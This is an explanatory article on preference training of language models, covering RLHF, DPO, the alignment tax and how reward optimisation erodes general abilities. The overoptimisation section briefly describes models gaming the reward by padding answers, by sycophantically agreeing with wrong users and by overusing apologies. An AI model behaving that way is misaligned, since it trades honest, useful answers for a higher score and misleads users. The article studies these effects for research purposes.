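# Reward maximisation and the loss of general ability in preference-trained language models

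## How preference training works and what can get worse

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. It comes late in the development of a chat assistant, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge, and it accounts for much of the difference between a program that continues text and one that answers questions in a way people like. Developers usually turn the judgements into a numerical reward and adjust the model until its answers score higher. Since at least 2022, researchers have reported that this adjustment can make a model worse at tasks the reward doesn't cover, such as translation and reading comprehension. Experiments can test how hard a developer can optimise for reward before that happens, and whether better training methods move the limit, but the answers depend heavily on what people mean by a few terms.

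### From predicting text to pursuing reward

Pre-training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but is awkward to use. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the prompt is "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the research institute Ai2 made by training Llama 3.1 further, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

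The further training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe most later work builds on. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. But good demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. So OpenAI also had contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt, for 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data was fairly noisy from the start.

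To get from rankings to numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every answer's score doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 2.5 means little on its own, and rewards from two reward models aren't comparable.

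A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. It is often a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, and training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their labellers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the new labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. This accuracy is close to the rate at which people agree with each other, but it still leaves plenty of room for systematic mistakes.

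Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model at the start of this stage, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favours answers the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the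 reference model to increase reward. Both terms are averages over the training prompts $\mathcal{D}$, so if those prompts include no French, neither term directly measures how the model responds to French prompts.

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored better than a second network, the value function, had predicted. It clips each update to limit how much a single batch of answers can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. It therefore needs no value function, which avoids training a second large network.

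Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to reach the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, and in that solution an answer's reward equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the prompt's term cancels, because only gaps count. What remains is the DPO loss:

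$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset of triples, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over it. Training changes only the weights $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are defined as above. $h_\theta$ is positive when the policy makes an answer more likely than the reference model does. Multiplied by $\beta$, it acts as an implicit reward, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and every pair contributes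 $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. The loss has no separate KL term, and the reference model enters only through the ratios.

The algorithms also differ in where their answers come from. PPO and GRPO train on answers the current policy has just produced, which are called on-policy data. In the standard DPO procedure, developers sample pairs from the reference model, have people judge them, and then keep the dataset fixed while the policy moves away from it. This data is off-policy, and even more so if developers reuse a public dataset that another model generated. The choice of algorithm doesn't fully determine whether the data is on-policy. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) mainly used rejection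 sampling fine-tuning, which trains on on-policy data without a reinforcement learning algorithm. In this method, developers draw several answers from the current model, keep the one with the highest reward, fine-tune on it in the ordinary supervised way, and repeat.

Current recipes have more stages than InstructGPT's three. Lambert describes Tülu 3 as going through SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million on-policy pairs, and then a short run of reinforcement learning on around 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Leading commercial models go through many rounds of training. The effect of preference training is hard to separate out in such models, so the cleaner evidence comes from research runs that isolate that stage.

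### Overoptimisation and forgetting

Suppose someone asks an assistant how long to boil an egg and gets six paragraphs. A plausible explanation is that the people who compared answers tended to prefer longer ones, the reward model learned this preference, and padding became an easy way for the policy to score well. This is called overoptimisation, where the reward score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a textbook, lists length among the common cases, along with sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user who is wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics (2026)* documents a reward model that had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

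InstructGPT may have shown mild overoptimisation. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility, and the reward model had probably learned to favour hedging. They didn't test this explanation or call the behaviour overoptimisation, but the two are consistent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment (2026)*, a survey, attributes overoptimisation to errors in the proxy reward. It reports that the problem also occurs in DPO, which has no explicit reward model, sometimes before one full pass through the data.

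Preference training can make a model forget abilities it had before. Someone who used an earlier model to translate letters from French may find the new assistant worse at it, even though nobody marked good translations down. When trained with plain PPO, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on French-to-English translation, the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. More than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English.

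Overoptimisation and forgetting can occur separately. A perfect reward model would prevent overoptimisation, but the trained model could still lose its ability in French. A model could also keep every old ability and pad all its answers. Overoptimisation shows up when people judge new answers to the kind of prompt used in training, and forgetting shows up on benchmarks for other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues included a separate defence for each in one objective, using a KL penalty against overoptimisation and a share of pre-training text against the benchmark losses. Which problem explains a particular failure depends on the preference data. If labellers compared plenty of code, the reward may well be the cause of bad code after training, but it can't be if they never saw any code.

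The term catastrophic forgetting comes from older work on neural networks and means the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* writes it as $\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_{t+1}) \gg \mathcal{L}_A(\theta_t)$, meaning that after an update for task B, the loss on task A is much higher than before. The guide adds that the old knowledge is destroyed and that only retraining brings it back. But the inequality shows only that performance on A has dropped, and the knowledge could still be intact in the weights but harder to elicit.

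### What "alignment tax" measures

The alignment tax is the fall in general benchmark scores from before alignment training to after it. If $\Phi$ is a model's score on a set of general benchmarks, then

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{after}})$$

and a positive value is a loss. The trouble is in the word "before". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning (2026)* counts from the pre-trained model, so any damage from SFT goes on the bill. Lin and colleagues count from the SFT model and so isolate the preference stage. Take a base model that scores 60, rises to 66 after SFT and drops to 63 after preference training. Counted from the SFT model the tax is 3 points; counted from the base model it is minus 3, a gain. Both figures are correct, and a reader who meets one of them without its baseline has learned very little.

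Sources also disagree about how the tax relates to forgetting. Lin and colleagues call it "inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue", while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the two as fundamentally distinct. The simplest way to separate them is to treat the tax as a measured drop in scores and forgetting as one possible cause. Scores can also fall for more mundane reasons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that formatting details affected results on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, much more than the alignment method they were testing did.

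The term *alignment tax* is older than that paper from the AI company Anthropic, which often gets the credit for it. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and attributed the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A wiki is weak evidence for a first use, but the idea is certainly older than the talk. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) described the cost as time, arguing that an aligned system needs extra code and testing. The version on the Alignment Forum proposes a threshold of 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. In this older sense, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry still gives, the tax includes developer time and computing power as well as lost performance.

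The other correction is that Askell and colleagues measured the tax from prompting and context distillation, not from training a policy on preferences. They introduce the tax as a general concern about alignment, and they test it on a long prompt of fourteen example conversations and on context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if that prompt were present. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada there was a small tax at every size. They warn that stronger interventions might well carry a tax. Lin and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper among studies finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback causes forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues are the better citation for that finding, because they applied the term to the benchmark losses of a preference-trained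 model. They also note that the tax matters in practice because a high one gives people an incentive to use the unaligned model.

### The same frontier or a better one

$\beta$, the learning rate and the number of training steps all affect how much reward and general ability a model ends up with. The Pareto frontier is the set of results in which neither quantity can improve without a loss in the other. *RL's Razor (2025)*, a study of forgetting under different training methods, had to train dozens of models with different settings to draw such frontiers, with performance on a new task on one axis and performance on earlier tasks on the other.

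Some invented numbers show why this matters. The starting model has a reward of 0 and a benchmark score of 60.

| Run | Reward | General benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Old method, large β | 1.0 | 59 |
| Old method, medium β | 2.0 | 57 |
| Old method, small β | 3.0 | 52 |
| New method P | 1.0 | 59 |
| New method Q | 2.5 | 58 |

Compared with the old method at small β, P recovers seven of the eight lost points, but a larger β would have done the same. P therefore offers a trade-off between reward and benchmark scores that the old method could already reach. Q beats the medium-β run on both reward and benchmarks, so it improves on the trade-off that the old method achieved in the table. Only a result like Q's supports the claim that a method lets developers pursue reward harder without harming the model.

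Lin and colleagues found both kinds of result. Early stopping, penalties on weight changes and several other remedies reduced the tax but also lowered reward, whereas averaging the weights from before and after training produced a frontier above nearly all the others. Such comparisons are fair only if each method is searched about equally well. If the old method got three runs and the new one got thirty, the new frontier will tend to look better for that reason alone. Comparing single checkpoints can also mislead. *Value Alignment Tax (2026)*, which measures how training a model on one value affects its other values, compared six checkpoints each of SFT and DPO and found that the two methods covered different regions of the trade-off.

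Both axes of a chart plotting reward against KL divergence can also mislead. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment (2026)* studies the frontier between the two and finds that PPO and GRPO fall short of the best possible even after an extensive search over settings. But KL divergence measures distance from the reference model, so a method could improve on that frontier without preserving any more of the model's reading comprehension. The reward axis is vulnerable to overoptimisation. If the score comes from the same reward model used in training, padding and apologies count as progress, and a method can appear to extend the frontier by exploiting the reward model more efficiently. The remedy is to use independent judges. Ouyang and colleagues did this by asking labellers who had produced none of the training data to compare InstructGPT's answers with GPT-3's.

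## How large the loss is

Published measurements of the alignment tax range from a steep fall in translation quality to a net gain in ability. Much of this variation arises because researchers compared different things. The evidence that best isolates the effect of preference training comes from small models.

### The first measurements

InstructGPT's benchmark losses made the loss of general ability a practical concern in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues measured these losses relative to GPT-3, so they include any damage from supervised fine-tuning as well as from PPO. Mixing pre-training text into the PPO updates reduced most of the losses. The results show that the problem exists, but they are a weak guide to its size elsewhere because they come from one model family and one training recipe.

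In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the result depended on model size. Their small models got worse on a wide range of tests after preference training. Their largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, got better on tests without worked examples in the prompt and did about as well as before on tests with them. Askell and colleagues had already seen a similar difference between small and large models on coding tests, using only a prompt instead of preference training.

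If a few worked examples bring the base model level with the trained one, preference training probably didn't add much knowledge. It more likely taught the large models to work out what a question required without examples to show them.

### What happens as reward rises

Lin and colleagues measured the loss of general ability throughout a training run, rather than only at the end. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and used the resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model as the baseline. The preference data was Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They then ran ten rounds of rejection sampling, drawing 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts in every round.

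As reward went up, scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation kept falling. Common sense, measured with the multiple-choice tests ARC, RACE and PIQA, first improved and then declined. A developer who stopped training early and tested only common sense would therefore have reported a gain in general ability, even though the same checkpoint was already worse at translation.

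Lin and colleagues chart this run alongside various remedies. Reading comprehension ranges from about 11 to 18 on F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Translation ranges from about 5 to 30 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Common-sense accuracy stays between roughly 53.8% and 55.2%. These ranges cover every method and setting on the charts, so their widths are upper limits on how much plain training lowered each score. Translation could have lost most of its score, while common-sense accuracy moved by little more than a percentage point.

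The loss looks milder in a stronger model. Zephyr-7B-β is a version of Mistral-7B that its developers trained with DPO after SFT. Lin and colleagues tested a series of blends between the SFT weights and the final weights, and reading comprehension scores ranged from about 38 to 42. On that evidence, DPO lowered the score by four or five points at most. But Zephyr differs from the OpenLLaMA model in size, data and algorithm, so we can't attribute the milder loss to any one of them.

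Lin and colleagues remark that DPO induces less alignment tax than other algorithms, and they interpret their own results the same way. But their DPO models also reached lower rewards than those trained with rejection sampling, so the lower tax may mean only that DPO changed the model less. When they plotted reward against benchmark scores, rejection sampling consistently had the better trade-off, though they add that the comparison isn't fair because DPO doesn't directly optimise the reward on the chart.

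### Individual abilities in newer models

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent survey of forgetting. It compared almost 30 trained models with the checkpoints they started from, using twelve public benchmarks that cover nearly 100 subjects. It tracked individual questions because knowing one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. If a model forgets one US president and learns another, its average score stays the same, but a user who asks about the first one gets a wrong answer.

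They count two kinds of change. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it. Backward transfer, $BT$, is the share that it answered wrongly before and correctly after. An ordinary comparison of averages measures only the difference:

$$\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before} = BT - F$$

If a model answers 700 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly both before and after training, the alignment tax on that test is zero, even if the model lost 100 correct answers and gained 100 others.

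Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting in the instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with much more on questions about culture and general knowledge. The same models gained substantially in mathematics. Models trained for reasoning from a base model, such as QwQ-32B and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, gained even more in mathematics and logic. Their forgetting was also generally low, but moderate for knowledge and large for culture. This training would therefore look like a clear improvement on a benchmark average dominated by mathematics, but might well show a loss on one built around cultural knowledge.

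Larger models tended to forget less in most of these comparisons, as in Anthropic's early results. The type and amount of further training also mattered. Instruction-tuned models that then trained on small reasoning datasets changed little in either direction. The OpenCodeReasoner models, which trained on a large but narrow set of code problems, forgot a lot and gained little. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, forgot very little, but Harmon and colleagues suspect that this was because its training had hardly changed it. Its gains were negligible even on the mathematics it was trained for.

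Overall, the study found far less forgetting than its researchers had expected from earlier work on continual learning. They cite a loss of about 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when Fernando and colleagues ran SFT and DPO in sequence, and about 10% when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task after another. But their own results are weak evidence about preference training specifically, because instruction-tuned releases usually combine supervised and preference stages, and reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards correct answers instead of preferred ones. They also group reasoning models trained by SFT with those trained by reinforcement learning, because the two behaved similarly.

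Standard benchmarks don't measure some abilities that change a lot. One is predicting what people will do, which Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models, each pair from the same provider, on 10,050 decisions people made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. For each decision, they gave the model the history of the game and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject". They then measured how closely these probabilities tracked people's actual choices.

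The base model did better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons, and its advantage grew with model scale, so the pattern of larger models losing less doesn't hold for every ability. The result reversed in simpler settings, where aligned models won about four times as often as base models on games played only once and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. That works well for one-off choices that game theory describes reasonably well, but badly when players bluff or retaliate after twenty rounds. Their ratio of wins counts narrow and wide wins equally, though. Most of the aligned models had gone through both SFT and preference training, so this result can't isolate the effect of preference training either.

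### Why the figures disagree

A good part of the confusion comes from the choice of baseline, because most of these comparisons start from the base model and so include the effects of SFT.

| Model | Compared with | Training in between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | SFT and PPO | Worse at reading, translation and HellaSwag |
| Anthropic's models, 2022 | Base models | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Worse when small; level or better when large |
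| OpenLLaMA-3B | SFT model | Rejection sampling | Worse at reading and translation; common sense up, then down |
| Zephyr-7B-β | SFT model | DPO | Up to four or five points worse at reading |
| Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | Base models | Instruction tuning | Gains in mathematics; losses in culture and knowledge |
| 120 pairs from 23 families | Base models | Usually SFT and preference training | Worse at predicting repeated games; better on one-off choices |

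Only the two rows that start from an SFT model isolate the effect of preference training. Both show losses, in models with seven billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can't easily make the same comparison on the leading commercial models, because the companies generally don't release the checkpoint from just before preference training. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so even the broader surveys cover models much older than those most people now use.

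Benchmarks also differ in how much a model can lose. On a four-option test, guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions a model can answer without guessing as $(k\bar a - 1)/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of options and $\bar a$ is the accuracy. By this estimate, a model with 40% accuracy on four options can answer about 20% of the questions without guessing, so it can't lose more than that. A small measured loss on a hard test may therefore mean that the model could answer few of the questions to begin with.

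Guessing creates the opposite problem when researchers follow individual questions, because a lucky guess before training and an unlucky one afterwards look like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these accidents:

$$F_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\mathrm{before}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a_{\mathrm{after}}\big)$$

The fraction estimates the share of questions the model got right by luck, since a model that guesses among $k$ options makes $k-1$ wrong guesses for every right one. The second factor is the overall error rate after training. In the paper's example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%. The paper reports forgetting of 10% before the correction and about 6% after it, but the formula gives a correction of only 2 points, which would leave 8%.

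The correction probably also removes too little. Suppose a model scores 80% both before and after training and knows exactly the same answers each time. It must know about 73% of them and guess on the other 27%. If it guesses afresh after training, 5% of all questions will go from right to wrong by chance (27% × ¼ × ¾). The formula subtracts only 1.3 points because it assumes that a question the model guessed before is no more likely than any other to go wrong later, although the model is likely to be guessing on the same questions again. Random sampling of the answers adds noise. Running the same checkpoint twice would show how many answers change without any training, which would be a better baseline for counting forgotten questions.

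Answer format can produce a large apparent loss by itself. If the correct answer to a reading question is "1912", a model that replies "1912" gets a full F1 score, while one that replies "The ship sank in 1912, during its first voyage" gets about 0.22 under SQuAD's scoring, because seven of its eight scored words aren't in the correct answer. If preference training encourages full sentences, reading scores will fall even when the model understands the passage just as well. This may explain some of the reading losses, but it can hardly explain the fall in translation, where the correct answer is itself a full sentence.

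Harmon and colleagues found clear cases of this when they read individual answers. When the options were numbers, some OpenCodeReasoner models answered with the number instead of the letter. Other models put their answers inside Python code. The measured forgetting therefore depended heavily on how the evaluators extracted answers. These are real failures to follow instructions, since a program that expects the letter B can't use the number 42. But a benchmark that records them as lost knowledge of history or biology will mislead anyone trying to fix them.

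Adding a few worked examples to the prompt is an easy way to check whether a lower score reflects real forgetting. If the examples restore the score, the model kept the knowledge and training changed only how it responds to a question without examples. If they don't, the case for forgetting is stronger. Harmon and colleagues describe a coding model that answered a question about a US president and then went on to write code, a problem that examples in the prompt reduced. Base models often do badly without examples because nothing in the prompt shows what form the answer should take, which makes the trained model's gain look larger. Harmon and colleagues therefore gave their base models examples to show the answer format.

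In tests by Shapira and colleagues, prompt format explained only part of base models' advantage over aligned models. Base models normally received plain text and aligned models received the chat format used in their training, and base models won by nearly ten to one. When both received plain text, base models won by five to one. When both received the chat format, which base models had never trained on, base models won by 5.3 to one.

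### The case for a negative tax

Some people argue that the alignment tax is often negative, meaning that alignment makes models more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses reinforcement learning from human feedback as its main example. This training makes the outputs of leading models less toxic and dangerous, and developers adopted it widely because it also made the models better at tasks and conversation. The essay calls this an early and imperfect example, and concedes that the technique probably won't scale.

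A developer with a large base model should clearly expect a more useful product after the full course of training. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Anthropic's large models improved on tests without worked examples, and Harmon and colleagues found gains in mathematics that were often bigger than the losses elsewhere.

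Labellers' judgements don't quite measure the alignment tax, because labellers judge the kinds of request that the training targeted and the losses show up elsewhere. Much of the gain also comes from making existing knowledge easier to reach, as Harmon and colleagues conclude about both instruction tuning and reasoning training from base models. SFT can supply a lot of that improvement before preference training begins. The wide adoption of preference training shows that developers thought it worthwhile overall, but they could reasonably have thought so while accepting some losses.

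Small losses in finished models also partly reflect developers' efforts to limit them, such as mixing pre-training text into InstructGPT's updates. Developers can also choose a checkpoint from before the losses become serious, so the released model may not show how much ability further training would have removed. In the OpenLLaMA run, common sense improved at first, then declined as reward kept rising. A small loss, or even a gain, at the reward level a developer chose is therefore good news about that model, but it doesn't show that the developer could raise reward much further without a larger loss.

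## Why training for reward erodes other abilities

A language model uses much the same weights to produce every answer, so an update that makes one kind of answer more likely also changes its answers to unrelated prompts, such as requests for translation. This change is often harmless. Researchers who study forgetting try to predict when it will be harmful, preferably from something a developer can measure during training. The best predictor so far is how much the model's answers have changed, which is not the same as how much its weights have changed.

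### How one update changes an old task

Let $L_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the loss on a task the model can already do, such as translation, and $L_{\mathrm{new}}$ the loss in the current training (in reinforcement learning, the expected reward with its sign reversed). One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\, g_{\mathrm{new}}$, where $g_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the gradient of the new loss. Expanding the old loss around $\theta$ gives the effect on the old task:

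$$L_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\mathrm{new}}) - L_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_{\mathrm{old}} \cdot g_{\mathrm{new}} + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\; g_{\mathrm{new}}^{\top} H\, g_{\mathrm{new}}$$

Here $g_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the gradient of the old loss and $H$ is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply it curves. For a small step the first term dominates. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and a step that lowers the new loss also lowers the old one. If the dot product is negative, the gradients conflict and the step raises the old loss.

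A simple example is a model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1. The old loss is $a^2 + b^2$, and the new loss is $(a-3)^2 + b^2$. Their gradients are $(2, 2)$ and $(-4, 2)$, with a dot product of $-8 + 4 = -4$. A gradient step on the new loss with $\eta = 0.1$ raises $a$ to 1.4 and lowers $b$ to 0.8. The new loss falls from 5 to 3.2, while the old loss rises from 2 to 2.6. Lowering $b$ reduces both losses, but raising $a$ increases the old loss by more than lowering $b$ reduces it. The first-order term accounts for 0.4 of the rise and the curvature term for the other 0.2. With a step one tenth the size, the first-order term shrinks to 0.04 and the curvature term to 0.002.

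The curvature term can raise the old loss even when the gradients don't conflict, so methods that remove the conflicting part of each gradient may not prevent all the damage. A pre-trained model is probably close to a minimum for many of its old tasks, so $g_{\mathrm{old}}$ is close to zero and the new gradient has little to conflict with. Moving the weights in a direction the old task is sensitive to still raises the old loss, roughly with the square of the distance moved. Optimisers such as AdamW also rescale the gradient before applying it, so the dot product that matters in practice is between $g_{\mathrm{old}}$ and the actual weight change.

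### Rewards that work against each other

Goals that a developer rewards together can also conflict. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with separate rewards for correct, short and clear answers. They tried seven established ways of combining the rewards, from a weighted sum to methods that balance the gradients. On some models, each method improved some objectives while making others worse, which they call cross-objective interference. One model trained with a weighted sum soon became less accurate as its answers became shorter and clearer. On another model, a method that treats the objectives as constraints kept accuracy high but did little to improve brevity or clarity. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, however, could improve on all three objectives with the same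 methods.

Interference appeared even where the objectives didn't conflict by the usual gradient-based definitions. This is a little puzzling, because Lu and Jiang also prove a version of the derivation above, which shows that a small enough step can't lower any reward whose gradient agrees with the update. The harm would have to come from steps that are too large, noisy gradient estimates, or conflicts that develop as the policy changes.

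Their own explanation concerns the answers the model currently gives. Let $s(x,y)$ be the combined score of an answer and $r_m(x,y)$ its reward on one objective, say accuracy. Consider a training step that multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta s(x,y)}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. The expected reward on that objective then changes by

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big(r_m(x,y),\, s(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

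The covariance is positive when the model's higher-scoring answers tend to be more accurate, and negative when they tend to be less accurate. Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a question. One is correct but long and muddled, so it earns one reward out of three and scores 1/3. The other is short and clear but wrong, and scores 2/3. At first, the model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. With $\eta = 0.3$, each step adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the wrong answer. The combined score rises at every step, while accuracy falls from 80% to about 50% after 14 steps and to about 20% after 28.

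Because the covariance depends on the current policy, its sign can change during training, so an objective can improve for a while and then decline. Lu and Jiang therefore raise an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. This method balanced the three objectives better than the others did, but it needs a reward for each ability it protects. They also try to explain why models differ by deriving conditions that guarantee that training on the combined score converges. These conditions fail if the model gives too little probability to the best answer, and Lu and Jiang acknowledge that convergence alone doesn't prevent interference.

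The covariance formula applies to any property of the answers, even one that nobody scores, but only for answers to the training prompts. It assumes that the answers to each prompt can change independently of the answers to other prompts. It therefore explains padding and lost accuracy on mathematics problems better than it explains a loss of French in a model trained on English conversations. That kind of loss has to come through the weights, which all prompts share.

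### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal looked for a single quantity that predicts such losses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, on picking up a can. For each task they compared SFT with reinforcement learning whose reward depended only on success or failure and which had no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT examples were correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a coding test, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

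Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks with almost no change on the old ones. SFT reached similar performance only by losing a good deal elsewhere. The loss was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop. The comparison was between the two methods' frontiers, so the result doesn't depend on one badly tuned SFT run.

Language models are too expensive to train to convergence hundreds of times, so the researchers also built a toy problem called ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The researchers first trained the network on both this task and FashionMNIST, which involves recognising items of clothing. They then trained it further on parity alone and measured forgetting by the loss of accuracy on clothing. Many policies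 can score 100% on parity, just as many answers to a chemistry question can be correct. Reinforcement learning could settle on any of these policies, while SFT had to copy an arbitrary choice, such as calling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

With about 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model, measured on the parity task. Two different SFT labellings gave different trade-offs between parity and clothing, but their points lay on the same curve. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Other measures did worse:

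| Change between base and trained model | $R^2$ with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the base model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the trained model's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Activations inside the network, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |
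| Weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The penalty in preference training uses the version that scored 0.93. The low scores for the three measures of weight change are more surprising. One of them counts changes more heavily if the old task is sensitive to them, so it should roughly track the curvature term in the derivation above, but it scored only 0.58. The most likely reason is that a whole training run moves the weights too far for an approximation around the starting point to hold.

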